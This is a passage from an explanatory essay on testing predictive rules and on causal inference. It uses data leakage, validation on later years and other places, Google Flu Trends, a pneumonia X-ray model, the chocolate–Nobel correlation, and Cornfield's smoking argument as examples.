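Kapoor and Narayanan closely examined four papers that had reported that complex machine learning models clearly outperformed logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, at predicting civil wars. Some of the papers had filled in missing values using the fitting and test data together, or had reused data prepared that way. Another had used predictors that stood in for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected these errors, the complex models did not substantially outperform logistic regression.

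Software can prevent some of these mistakes. *Common pitfalls and recommended practices*, from the guide to the widely used machine learning library scikit-learn, recommends combining every step into a "pipeline", which automatically prepares and selects the variables again inside each fold. But a pipeline doesn't detect an improper predictor or two scans of the same patient, and it doesn't stop anyone from running it many times and reporting the best result.

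Kapoor and Narayanan therefore also want researchers to publish a form that explains, step by step, why their results are free of leakage. Checking that explanation requires the data and code, since nobody could have found the errors in the civil war studies just by reading the papers.

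## Testing on later years and other places

Holdout samples and cross-validation usually test a rule on cases from the same years and places as the cases used to fit it. Predicting accurately is harder when people apply the rule in a later year or another country. Out-of-time validation tests the rule on data from a later period, and external validation tests it on data from other places, groups or sources.

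### Why random splits flatter a rule

When data have an order, a random split makes prediction too easy. Suppose a yearly figure follows a random walk with typical steps of 1 unit. If an analyst holds out one year at random, the years on either side usually stay in the fitting data, and averaging them gives a typical error of 0.7 units. Someone forecasting five years ahead has no data from after the target year, so the best guess is the latest value, which has a typical error of 2.2 units.

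Testing on a random split of the years can also fail to expose a chance correlation. If two unrelated random walks correlate strongly over 40 years, a random half of those years will show almost the same correlation as the other half. But if the analyst finds a correlation in the first 20 years and checks the last 20, the correlation has only an even chance of keeping its sign, because the steps in the two periods are unrelated.

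A random split also leaves the training and test data with similar surroundings. Bell and Wang discuss software that distinguishes cows from camels partly by the background, because most photographs show cows on grass and camels in deserts. Held-out photographs from the same collection follow the same pattern, so the software does well on them, but it tends to mistake a cow on sand for a camel.

### Testing forward in time

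The cleanest test on later years uses data that didn't exist when the rule was fitted, because they can't have influenced the fit. The analyst writes down the variables, the coefficients and the standard for success, waits for new data, and then applies the rule unchanged. But with yearly figures, collecting enough data can take decades.

Rolling-origin testing gets many forward tests out of old data:

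1. choose a cut-off date and fit the rule only on data from before it
2. predict the next period
3. move the cut-off forward and repeat
4. average the errors.

Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, used this design on 29,315 ratios of figures mostly from company accounts. For each ratio, they simulated buying the tenth of stocks at one extreme and betting against the tenth at the other. Each June, they sorted these strategies into five groups by their average return over the past 30 years and recorded their return over the next year. The worst group had lost an average of 0.59% a month, and it lost 0.49% a month in the following year. If the past losses had been pure luck, the later average would have been close to zero. An investor could have profited, before trading costs, by reversing the bets.

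A rolling test is less strict than waiting for new data, because the analyst already knows the history and can keep changing the rule until it would have worked.

Some forward tests also need a gap between the fitting and test periods. For example, a hospital may want to predict which patients will return within 12 months. It won't know the full outcome for patients discharged in December 2024 until December 2025, so it can't use them to fit a rule for January 2025. The fitting data should end a year before the test begins. Companies publish their accounts some time after the financial year ends, so Chen and colleagues waited six months after each company's year-end before using that year's accounts.

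### Baselines

A rule is useful only if it beats a baseline, meaning a forecast that people could make without the rule. For yearly figures, the usual baseline is last year's value, or last year's value plus the average yearly change if there is a trend. For seasonal figures, it is the value from the same season last year. In a rolling test, the analyst recalculates the baseline at each cut-off.

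In a series with a year-to-year autocorrelation of 0.9, predictions copied from the previous year have a correlation of 0.9 with the actual values. A rule whose predictions have a correlation of 0.85 does worse than copying.

Checking whether a correlation is still significant in later years is a poor substitute for a baseline. In Granger and Newbold's simulations, about 76% of pairs of unrelated 50-step random walks had a significant correlation. About half of those would match the sign of an earlier fluke, so a fluke would pass a test on 50 later years about 38% of the time, rather than the 2.5% expected if the data points were independent.

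### Leaving out whole places

To test whether a rule works elsewhere, the analyst leaves out a whole region, hospital or data source, fits the rule on the rest, and checks its predictions on the one left out. The analyst repeats this for each region, hospital or source. A simple baseline for comparison is to predict the average outcome in the places used for fitting.

*Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, a review of software for diagnosing the disease, includes a model tested on Czech, Hungarian, American and Colombian data. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates for people with and without the disease, was about 82% in internal tests. When the researchers left one language at a time out of the training data and tested the model on it, balanced accuracy fell to between 38% and 65%. Guessing gives 50%, so the model did worse than guessing on at least one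 language.

### Butter in Bangladesh

*Stupid Data Miner Tricks* (Leinweber, 1995) warns investors about data dredging. Leinweber searched a United Nations database for figures that matched the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' share prices, from 1983 to 1993. Butter production in Bangladesh alone accounted for 75% of the variation in the index. Adding US butter and cheese production raised this to 95%, and adding the number of sheep in both countries raised it to 99%.

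Leinweber says the butter data came from a lucky search and that almost anything would have worked for the other variables. This is plausible with so few years, since even without a search, three columns of random numbers would account for 30% of the variation in 11 independent data points on average.

He calls the fit useless before 1983 and after 1993 but doesn't measure how badly it failed. He gives figures for a more extreme example, a curve with ten adjustable numbers that passed exactly through the ten year-end values from 1983 to 1992. He reports that it predicted −64,311 for the end of 1993, when the index was around 450. Using the 1992 value as the prediction would have missed by less than 10%. When he added 1993 and fitted a new curve, it predicted 82,931 for 1994.

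Extending the first curve by a year means adding and subtracting multiples of the ten past values, some multiplied by more than 200. This turns ordinary ups and downs into enormous swings. Leinweber warns that spreadsheets aren't precise enough for the calculation, so the exact predictions matter less than how absurd they are.

He recommends holding back a later period and, if there are many stocks, some of the stocks too. For example, an analyst could build a rule on stocks with symbols from A to L and test it on M to Z. This can catch flukes specific to individual stocks, but all the stocks go through the same booms and crashes, so it can't replace testing on a later period.

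### Published stock predictors

Finance journals have published many predictors of which stocks will do best. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) tested 97 of them from 80 studies. For most predictors, they simulated buying the fifth of stocks predicted to do best and betting against the fifth predicted to do worst.

"Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?" compared the returns of portfolios based on published predictors over three periods: the years in each original study (about 27 on average), the time between the end of its data and its publication (about 5 years), and the years after publication (about 13). The average return was 58.2 basis points a month in the first period. It was 15.0 points (26%) lower in the second and 33.7 points (58%) lower in the third.

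If all the predictors had been flukes, their returns should have dropped to around zero as soon as the original samples ended. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% drop as the most that chance and selection could explain, because some investors probably knew about the predictors before publication. They attribute the further 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the research and traded on it, moving prices and reducing the profit. Returns after publication were lower for predictors that were cheaper to trade on, which supports this explanation.

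A pattern can fail in later years because it was a fluke or because it was real but later disappeared. Testing it on data randomly held out from the original years can help separate these explanations, since a fluke would probably fail that test and a real pattern would probably pass.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether predictors from published research last longer than those from a blind search. They matched about 200 published predictors with accounting ratios that had merely passed a significance test in the same years. After the original samples ended, the published predictors kept 53% of their returns and the ratios found by the search kept 51%. A large search is a good reason to distrust a result until someone tests it on new data, but it doesn't show that the result is false.

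The predictors have become much less useful since. Chen and Welch (2026) combined a test on later years with a test on different stocks in *What Useful Alphas?*. The table shows the median return of about 200 published predictors, in basis points per month.

| Period | All stocks | Without the smallest companies |
|---|---|---|
| Through 2005 | 48 | 26 |
| After 2005 | 19 | 7 |

A return of 7 basis points a month is less than 1% a year, and even small trading costs would cancel it out. The figures after 2005 may even be slightly too high, because some of the studies came out as late as 2016 and could have used data from those years.

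Chen and Welch also checked how much the predictors' t-statistics varied. If every predictor were worthless, luck alone would give a variance of about 1. For larger companies after 2005, the variance was 1.09, so luck could explain nearly all the differences between predictors. Adjusting for luck reduced the best predictor's estimated return from 66 basis points a month to 6. They still think the original findings were real and that investors have since traded away most of the profit.

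Predicting the whole market, as Leinweber pretended to do, has also proved difficult. Amit Goyal, Ivo Welch and Athanasse Zafirov re-examined 46 variables proposed as predictors, and UCLA Anderson Review reports that many didn't hold up.

### Google Flu Trends

A rule can pass one test on later data and fail the next. In 2008, Google launched Flu Trends, which used searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Official figures took one or two weeks to appear. Google's engineers had compared 50 million search terms with the official figures from 2003 to 2007 and combined the 45 that matched best into a model. When they tested it on 42 later weeks, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures across nine regions.

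In *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (2013), Olson, Konty and colleagues compared the original model's fitting period with a longer period of later use. They also examined an updated model that Google introduced in autumn 2009. The table shows R² for both models.

| Area | Original model, fitting period | Original model, later use | Updated model, fitting period | Updated model, later use |
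|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Mid-Atlantic states | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| New York | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.77 |

The original model failed when swine flu arrived in spring 2009. It picked up only about 3% of the extra flu-like illness in the United States. In New York City, flu-like illness peaked at 14.3% of emergency department visits, while the model estimated 1.4%. One likely reason is that flu had come in winter throughout the years used to fit the model, so searches that merely follow the seasons could match it. Searches about high school basketball, for example, were among the 100 best matches, though not among the 45 that Google used.

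Google fitted the updated model to data that included the first 20 weeks of the pandemic. The model reproduced 94% of the extra illness that spring, but this didn't test it, because those weeks were in the data used to fit it. Its next big failure came in the winter of 2012–13, when it estimated that flu-like illness peaked at 10.6% of doctor visits, compared with an official peak of 6.1%.

R² for that season was 0.90 despite this error, because the estimates rose and fell at roughly the right times. A forward test should therefore measure the size of the errors as well as the correlation.

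Google's estimates were also less accurate than a simple forecast based on older official figures and the time of year. Their average error was 0.49 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for the simple forecast. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23, so the searches did contain some useful information. But Google kept changing its search engine, for example by suggesting related searches, which could change how often people searched for a term even if the amount of flu stayed the same. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

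### A pneumonia detector at another hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. They measured its AUC, the probability that it rates a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The network's AUC was 0.931 on X-rays of other patients from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana.

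The problem was that the hospital alone predicted pneumonia, which appeared in 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of those from NIH. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one scored 0.861. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. If each X-ray with pneumonia is paired with each one without it, the rule therefore ranks 73% of pairs correctly. Another 25% of pairs come from a single hospital and count as half right, which brings the total to about 0.86.

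A second network, trained to identify the hospital from the images, was right more than 99.9% of the time. Bell and Wang point to a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, in slightly different positions at different hospitals.

When Zech and colleagues tested the pneumonia network on each original hospital separately, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The network therefore wasn't clearly worse at reading X-rays in Indiana. The score of 0.931 was misleading because it partly measured how well the network could tell the two hospitals apart.

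An experiment supported this explanation. When Zech and colleagues selected X-rays so that pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new X-rays from the original two. When they made pneumonia about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network's score improved at those two hospitals but not in Indiana.

Software for reading medical scans still often does worse at new hospitals. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviewed six studies, and all six found a decline, though some declines were small. In the worst case, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared fell from 94% to 70% when researchers tested the software on older patients. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 18.8% of studies included external validation,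 which means testing on data from a separate source. It suggests that teams with better methods may be more likely to attempt it.

Some software still works well when tested in a new place. Hahlbohm, Starke and colleagues (2026), in *External validation of a top-ranked model from the RSNA pulmonary embolism detection*, tested a program that finds blood clots in the lungs, using scans of 1,038 patients in Dresden. Its AUC was 0.94, compared with 0.89 in its developer's tests. However, the researchers excluded scans with ambiguous reports, which probably made the task easier. The program also missed 45 of the 72 patients who had only very small clots. The researchers cite a 2022 review in which 81% of algorithms did worse on external data, and nearly a quarter did worse by at least 0.1.

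### What these tests can't detect

The pneumonia network relied on a non-causal association, because the hospital was linked to both the look of the image and the chance of pneumonia. A random holdout couldn't reveal this, but external validation in Indiana did, because the association didn't hold there. Testing in new places can expose a non-causal association only if it changes from place to place. The moon makes bright nights and large tides go together every year and on most coasts, so that association would pass tests on both later years and other places.

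Two series that keep trending, such as bread prices in Britain and sea levels in Venice, will also pass an out-of-time test. Comparison with a good baseline would reveal the problem, because extending the past trend in bread prices would predict them better than sea levels would. But beating a baseline shows only that a variable helps with prediction, not that changing it would have any effect.

### Chocolate and the prizes since 2011

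Messerli counted prizes up to 2011, so an analyst could test his correlation on the prizes from 2012 to 2026. The analyst would take the line fitted to Messerli's 23 countries, scale it down from 111 years of prizes to 15, and compare its predictions with each country's new laureates. The baseline prediction would be that each country keeps winning at its past rate. Chocolate consumption would probably predict the new prizes less accurately than this baseline, because universities and research budgets change slowly.

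A weaker test is whether chocolate consumption correlates positively with the new prizes, and it probably would. That would make it less likely that the original correlation came from luck in who won before 2012. But the correlation would also persist if it came from a coincidence shared by the Nordic countries, or from wealth, since the rich countries on the graph are mostly still rich. The number of IKEA stores would probably correlate with the new prizes too.

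The new prizes wouldn't fully solve the timing problem either, because many reward old work. François Englert and Peter Higgs won the 2013 physics prize for theories they published in 1964, so chocolate eaten in 2010 couldn't have helped them develop those theories.

A failed test on later years would be hard to interpret, because 15 years of prizes is a small sample. At its past rate, Sweden would have about four new laureates, but chance could easily make that two or six.

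Maurage and colleagues, Roberts and Winters, and Doi and colleagues all published their reanalyses by 2014, too early for this test. The more recent figures in the Japanese study notes still give a correlation of 0.70. But if those figures count every prize since 1901, as Messerli's did, most of the prizes are in both sets.

Data from new countries would be more informative than data from later years, especially if the countries are rich but their people eat little chocolate. Messerli's line should predict too few laureates for those countries if wealth produces the prizes, and about the right number if chocolate does. South Korea and Singapore are less suitable for this test because they became rich only in recent decades, so a low number of laureates there could mean that their research hasn't had time to win prizes.

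## How people read such graphs, and how much the graphs prove

Most people who came across the chocolate graph in October 2012 had only a short news story, perhaps with the graph beside it, and none of these tests to help them decide how seriously to take it.

### How the press reported it

The Associated Press treated the story lightly. Its reporters, Marchione and Ritter, told readers to be skeptical and pointed out that the journal had published the work as a "note", not a rigorous, peer-reviewed study. Sven Lidin, chairman of the Nobel chemistry committee, was giggling too much to say a lot when they asked him about it. He doubted there was any direct cause and effect, and said he would first want to know how chocolate consumption correlates with GDP.

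One website ran this story under the headline "Eat more chocolate, win more Nobels?" CBS News ran almost the same text under the headline *Eating chocolate may help you win Nobel Prize*, which presents a pattern among countries as a tip for the reader.

Some outlets went further. ConfectioneryNews' *Eating chocolate produces Nobel prize winners, says study* (2012) presented the effect as a finding in its headline, although the article admitted that nobody knows how much chocolate the winners ate. Healio's *Study associates eating chocolate with winning Nobel prizes* (2012) reported that chocolate consumption "appears to be up among Nobel laureates", but Messerli hadn't measured laureates' consumption. Swissinfo's *Does chocolate help you win a Nobel prize?* called his article "humorous but scientifically sound". It also said the United States would need an extra 125 million kg of chocolate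 *per person* per year, when that figure was for the whole country. These examples don't show what share of the coverage was misleading.

Several laureates joked about the correlation. According to the BBC's *Does chocolate make you clever?*, the physicist Eric Cornell first credited chocolate with essentially all his success, then said he regretted his rash remarks and asked the media to respect his family's privacy. Rolf Zinkernagel, who won the 1996 medicine prize, said he had never eaten more than half a kilogram of chocolate a year. Peter Doherty, who shared that prize, wrote in The Conversation's *More chocolate means better Nobel prize odds* that he couldn't remember whether he had filled in Golomb's survey of laureates. He also quoted an anonymous laureate who wasn't fond of chocolate, but whose wife ate it almost every day and had yet to win a Nobel.

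Cornell also made a serious point, quoted in Popular Science's *The More Chocolate A Nation Eats, The More Nobel Prizes It Gets*. He said that scientists look at hundreds of things and announce the two that correlate without mentioning those that don't.

### Did scientists fall for it?

Maurage and colleagues wrote that recent scientific publications had taken the claim about flavanols and cognition "very seriously", and cited two. One is by Kayser, whose first reaction was that the article must be a joke. The other, Linthwaite and Fuller's *Milk, chocolate and Nobel prizes*, is a letter about milk consumption and laureates that lists "Milk taken with cereal" and "Chocolate taken anytime" among its competing interests.

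Doi and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, wrote that the result had been treated as fact in several publications and accepted and extended in a letter in *Nature*. They probably meant the letter by Golomb, who warned that the laureates might have been joking in their answers. A later letter, *Milk, chocolate and Nobel prizes: potential role of lactose intolerance and chromosome 2*, also includes a joking disclaimer about its writers' taste for chocolate and cheese.

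So the publications cited as examples of people being fooled were partly jokes. They can still do harm, because they reported real correlations and biological mechanisms in the usual scientific format, and someone who reads only the abstract or a citation won't see the jokes.

### What Messerli said

Messerli said in an interview for WGBH's *The secret to genius?* (2012) that he had been reviewing a paper on flavanols and plotted the figures one rainy afternoon in a Kathmandu hotel. He said that he had published about 800 papers, all of which depended on p-values, and now had a p-value of 0.0001 for "a completely nonsensical relation". Smithsonian Magazine's *More Chocolate, More Nobels* quotes a Reuters report in which he called the whole idea absurd but the data legitimate.

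This is hard to reconcile with his article, in which he called chocolate the most likely cause. Popular Science concluded that he had published the correlation to expose the weakness of p-values. That may be right, but he doesn't make that point in the article. According to The Vienna Review's *“Dark gold” as brain food* (2012), he believed that chocolate has health effects, so he may have been serious about the flavanols and joking about the prizes.

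The Conversation's *What a link between chocolate and Nobel prizes reveals about our trust* says the scientists involved did little to correct the misreadings. This seems unfair to Messerli, who called the correlation nonsense in interviews within days.

According to the interview, Messerli already knew that Switzerland led the world in both chocolate and laureates per head, and he guessed that China would be low on both. His comparison was therefore not completely blind, because Switzerland's place at the top of both lists had suggested it. This probably changes the p-value only slightly, since the graph includes 21 other countries.

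### Judging cause from a chart

Experiments show how people read such graphs better than newspaper cuttings do. In *Illusion of Causality in Visualized Data*, Xiong, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) generated 100 data points with a correlation of 0.6 and showed them to 136 people in the United States under four sets of labels: smoking and lung cancer, breakfasts and school grades, spending on sports tickets and fitness, and use of Internet Explorer and homicides. Each person saw one topic as a bar graph, one as a line graph, one as a scatter plot and one as text. Participants wrote down their conclusions, then rated how much they agreed with a causal statement, such as that students would get better grades if they ate breakfast more often.

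| Format | Average agreement with the causal statement (0–100) | Drew a causal conclusion in their own words |
|---|---|---|
| Two bars | 77 | 34% |
| Text comparing two groups | 71 | 39% |
| Line graph | 68 | 18% |
| Scatter plot | 67 | 21% |

People were much more likely to agree with a causal statement than to come up with one themselves. The format affected agreement, but the plausibility of the causal claim affected it far more. After allowing for the other factors in the analysis, plausibility accounted for 27% of the remaining variation in agreement and format for about 3%.

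Everyone who drew a causal conclusion took the quantity on the horizontal axis as the cause. Messerli put chocolate on that axis. If he had swapped the axes, more readers might have thought that countries eat chocolate to celebrate their prizes.

A second experiment, with 129 people and meaningless labels, tested whether grouping the data makes a link look more causal. Agreement with the causal statement averaged 85 when the chart showed two groups, 83 with eight and 64 with sixteen. Agreement that the quantities were correlated fell similarly, from 92 to 70. Averaging hides the scatter within each group, so people probably saw a stronger pattern and drew a stronger conclusion. Each dot on the chocolate graph also averages over millions of people.

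In a third experiment, charts of ungrouped data got lower ratings, and people saw dots as more causal than bars (55 against 43). So bar graphs don't always mislead more than scatter plots. The problem seems to be the combination of bars and only two groups, possibly because it reminds people of a controlled experiment.

### What people believe beforehand

Wang, Borland and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data*, measured beliefs before showing any charts. They asked 92 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how much one thing causes the other in each of 56 pairs. Five pairs came from Vigen's website, and they got the five lowest ratings. For ice cream sales and shark attacks, 86 of the 92 people chose 1.

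Another 229 people then rated the same pairs with invented data in a chart. For line charts, the results fit this equation:

rating = 0.91 + 0.56 × prior + 1.74 × link − 0.14 × prior × link

Here "prior" is the average rating without a chart, and "link" runs from 0 for a flat line to 1 for a steep one. For a pair with a prior of 1, the predicted rating is 1.5 with a flat line and 3.1 with a steep one, so a steep line moves an absurd claim to the middle of the scale. For a pair with a prior of 4, the predicted rating is about 3.2 even with a flat line, which is close to the rating for the absurd claim with a steep line. These are averages, and the full model accounted for only 17% of the variation in ratings, so individuals differed a great deal.

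A follow-up, *Contextualization or Rationalization?* (Wang, Borland and colleagues, 2026), examined how people explain ambiguous scatter plots, using 60 people online and 10 others who thought aloud. People tended to accept patterns that matched their beliefs and add what they already knew, but they tended to explain away patterns that didn't match by citing confounders, missing data or biased selection. The study is small and mostly qualitative, but this asymmetry is worrying because confounders can also produce correlations that people expect. Lidin's question about GDP would have been just as good if the graph had shown research spending instead of chocolate.

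Kale, Wu and Hullman (2021), in *Causal Support*, compared people's judgments with a calculation of how strongly the data favoured one causal explanation over another. A perfect reader's confidence would change one-for-one with the strength of the evidence, measured on a logarithmic scale. According to *What should we expect in comparing human causal inference to Bayesian models?* (2021), people were not very sensitive to the strength of the evidence with any of the charts tested. Wang and colleagues' follow-up adds that people may give too little weight to sample size.

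### Headlines, press releases and graphs that persuade

The wording around a graph can also affect how causal the relationship seems. In 2017, Rachel Adams and colleagues at Cardiff University reported four experiments in which people judged how causal various headlines were. Readers distinguished "makes" from "can make", and both from weaker phrases, but they didn't consistently distinguish "might cause" from "linked to" or "associated with". A journalist who writes "linked" may therefore give readers much the same impression as one who writes "might cause".

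Exaggeration often starts in press releases. In 2014, Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the research papers behind them. A third of the releases made stronger causal claims than the papers did. When a release did this, 81% of the resulting news stories did the same, compared with 18% when it didn't. This is itself a correlation, and press officers and journalists may both be more likely to exaggerate on some topics. Adams and colleagues later ran a randomized trial with 312 press releases and found no sign that more careful wording reduced news coverage.

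Repeat experiments have not supported a well-known claim that graphs persuade simply by looking scientific. Aner Tal and Brian Wansink reported that 97% of people believed a drug was effective when its description came with a simple graph that added no information, compared with 68% of those who read the text alone. Pierre Dragicevic and Yvonne Jansen repeated the experiment four times, with 623 people in total. They found that the graph was no more persuasive than the text alone, and sometimes less, though it may have helped people understand the figures slightly better. The chocolate graph probably appealed to people more because of its pattern and subject than because it was a graph.

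### Does teaching help?

Many people can repeat that correlation is not causation but can't apply it. Xiong and colleagues describe a participant who looked at a clear upward pattern and wrote that the two variables were "uncorrelated", apparently because a causal link made no sense to them. More educated participants gave slightly lower causal ratings in the first experiment but slightly higher ones in the third.

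Specific training seems to work better than general education. In the 1980s, Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Richard Nisbett tested graduate students on statistical and methodological problems, including everyday ones. Psychology students improved by roughly 70% over two years, while chemistry students barely improved. The students had chosen their own subjects, so the groups may have differed from the start, but comparing each group with its own earlier scores removes much of that problem.

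Shorter lessons can also have some effect. Itxaso Barberia and colleagues taught teenagers to ask how often an outcome happens *without* the supposed cause, then had them judge fake medicines. These students judged the medicines more realistically than teenagers who did the task before the lesson. The test came straight after the lesson, so it doesn't show whether they would ask the same question about a newspaper graph a year later.

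### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. It is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the odds afterwards:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 changes nothing, however striking the evidence looks.

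One claim is that the flavanols in chocolate substantially raise a country's number of Nobel laureates. The evidence is a positive correlation of at least 0.79 across 23 countries. Suppose the probability of such a correlation is 0.6 if the claim is true, and 0.4 if chocolate has no effect and a common cause, such as wealth, affects both chocolate consumption and the number of laureates. The likelihood ratio is then 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Someone who had given the claim a 1% chance, and a common cause 99%, should now give the claim about 1.5%.

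This calculation hasn't used the p-value, because the p-value concerns a third explanation, chance. The table includes chance as an explanation, for someone who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance of no association at all. If the countries were independent, the probability of a correlation this strong by luck would be 7 in a million, and half that for a positive one. The other figures in the table are hypothetical.

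| Explanation | Belief before | Probability of the correlation | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 0.0000035 | under 0.001% |
| Common cause, no effect of chocolate | 49% | 0.4 | 97% |
| Chocolate has an effect | 1% | 0.6 | 3% |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the other two figures in its row, divided by the total of the three products. The graph almost rules out chance, but nearly all of the probability removed from chance shifts to the common cause. Even if the p-value were a billion times smaller, the final figure for chocolate would still be 3%.

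The result depends much more on the 0.4, the probability that a common cause would produce so strong a correlation. If that probability were 0.1, the likelihood ratio between the last two explanations would be 6, and the graph would be stronger evidence. The IKEA correlation makes a probability that low harder to believe.

The same calculation can include other evidence. If the lack of a correlation between tea and laureates is half as probable when flavanols help people win Nobel Prizes as when they don't, its likelihood ratio is 0.5. That would lower the 3% to about 1.5%.

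### Tight fits, famous journals and plausible mechanisms

A tight fit impresses people, and it should make them doubt that the correlation arose by chance. But it favours a causal effect over a common cause only if a common cause would be unlikely to produce such a tight fit.

A journal's reputation is evidence for a claim if the journal is less likely to publish the claim when it is false. The Conversation's essay on trust argues that journalists took publication in the *New England Journal of Medicine* as a sign of quality and missed that the chocolate article was in a section for lighter pieces. The journal had published such pieces before, and WGBH mentions a 1984 study of the probable poisoning of characters in *The Scarlet Letter* and a report on "Hogwarts Headaches". The journal's reputation adds little support to a causal claim that its editors may have published for fun.

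A plausible mechanism is a good reason to start with a higher probability that a correlation is causal, but it should count only once. HuffPost UK's *Want to win a Nobel Prize?* said dark chocolate had shown benefits in studies "such as in the case of our Nobel laureates". The article uses the flavanol research to make the graph believable, then uses the graph as further evidence that flavanols are beneficial.

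The proposed mechanism, that cocoa improves cognition, has also become less convincing since 2012. *From Cocoa to Chocolate* describes two trials that found no cognitive benefit. COSMOS-Mind tested three years of daily cocoa extract, and the other trial tested eight weeks of dark chocolate in healthy older adults. The paper also describes a 2021 review in which 11 of 15 studies found an improvement in at least one area of cognition. But if each study had tested ten unrelated abilities, about six of the fifteen would have found a significant result in at least one by luck. *Cocoa polyphenols in brain health* also finds the human results mixed. Even a reliable benefit for memory in old age would not show that chocolate affects how many Nobel Prizes a country wins.

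### Judging by plausibility alone

Absurd examples show clearly that correlations can mislead, but they may also teach people to judge a claim by whether it sounds silly. That test is enough to reject a causal link between Internet Explorer and murder, so someone who practises only on such cases can get every answer right without using statistics. They may then accept a confounded correlation because it sounds sensible.

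Popular Science called the chocolate correlation "false". The causal claim is probably false, but the correlation is in the data, and other researchers have reproduced it. In Scientific American's *Chocolate consumption and Nobel Prizes*, a chemist was sure that flavanols couldn't be responsible for any improvement in cognition. He admitted that he hadn't read the literature on the subject, so his confidence wasn't based on the evidence, though he may be right.

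Messerli told the BBC that people who see a correlation think of causation "in one way or another", and that in general they are right. His point usefully qualifies the slogan that correlation is not causation, because a stable correlation usually has some causal explanation, even if neither quantity affects the other. He gave the example of post-war Germany, where new housing reduced both stork numbers and births, because it destroyed the storks' habitat and the homes were too small for large families. His claim is too strong, however, for correlations found by a large search.

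### Smoking and lung cancer

Some correlations are causal. McGill University's discussion of the chocolate graph gives smoking and lung cancer as an example. By the late 1950s, several studies had found that cigarette smokers were roughly nine times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer. Nobody could randomly assign people to smoke for decades, and the statistician R. A. Fisher argued that certain genes might make people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer.

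In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues answered by working out how strong such a confounder would have to be. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that some trait multiplies the risk of lung cancer by K. If a share s of smokers and a share n of non-smokers have the trait, smokers' risk divided by non-smokers' risk is

[1 + s(K − 1)] / [1 + n(K − 1)]

This can't exceed K, so the trait would have to multiply the risk at least ninefold. It also can't exceed s/n, however large K is, so the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 10% of non-smokers had it, at least 90% of smokers would need it, and even if every smoker had it, it would have to multiply the risk by 81 to produce a ninefold difference. Nobody had found a gene or anything else that came close to meeting these conditions.

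The argument doesn't prove that no such trait exists, and it doesn't address other problems, such as badly measured smoking habits. But it makes a ninefold difference very improbable unless smoking causes cancer. If the difference were 50 times as probable with a causal effect as without one, someone who had seen a 10% chance that smoking causes cancer should raise that to about 85%.

Other evidence supported the same conclusion. Heavier smokers had higher risks, which a gene could explain if it also made people smoke more. The risk was also lower among people who had quit. This is harder to explain by genes, because quitting doesn't change them, although people who manage to quit may differ from those who don't. Tobacco tar also caused tumours in laboratory animals, where inherited smoking habits couldn't be the reason.

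The chocolate graph is much weaker evidence when judged by Cornfield's question. GDP per head alone could account for more than half of the correlation. Other confounders would have to be fairly strong to explain the rest, but not implausibly strong for countries that differ in education, history and climate.

Yet chocolate consumption correlates much more strongly with Nobel Prizes than smoking does with lung cancer. If half of a population smokes, and 9% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers get lung cancer, the correlation between smoking and the disease is only 0.18, because most smokers never get it.
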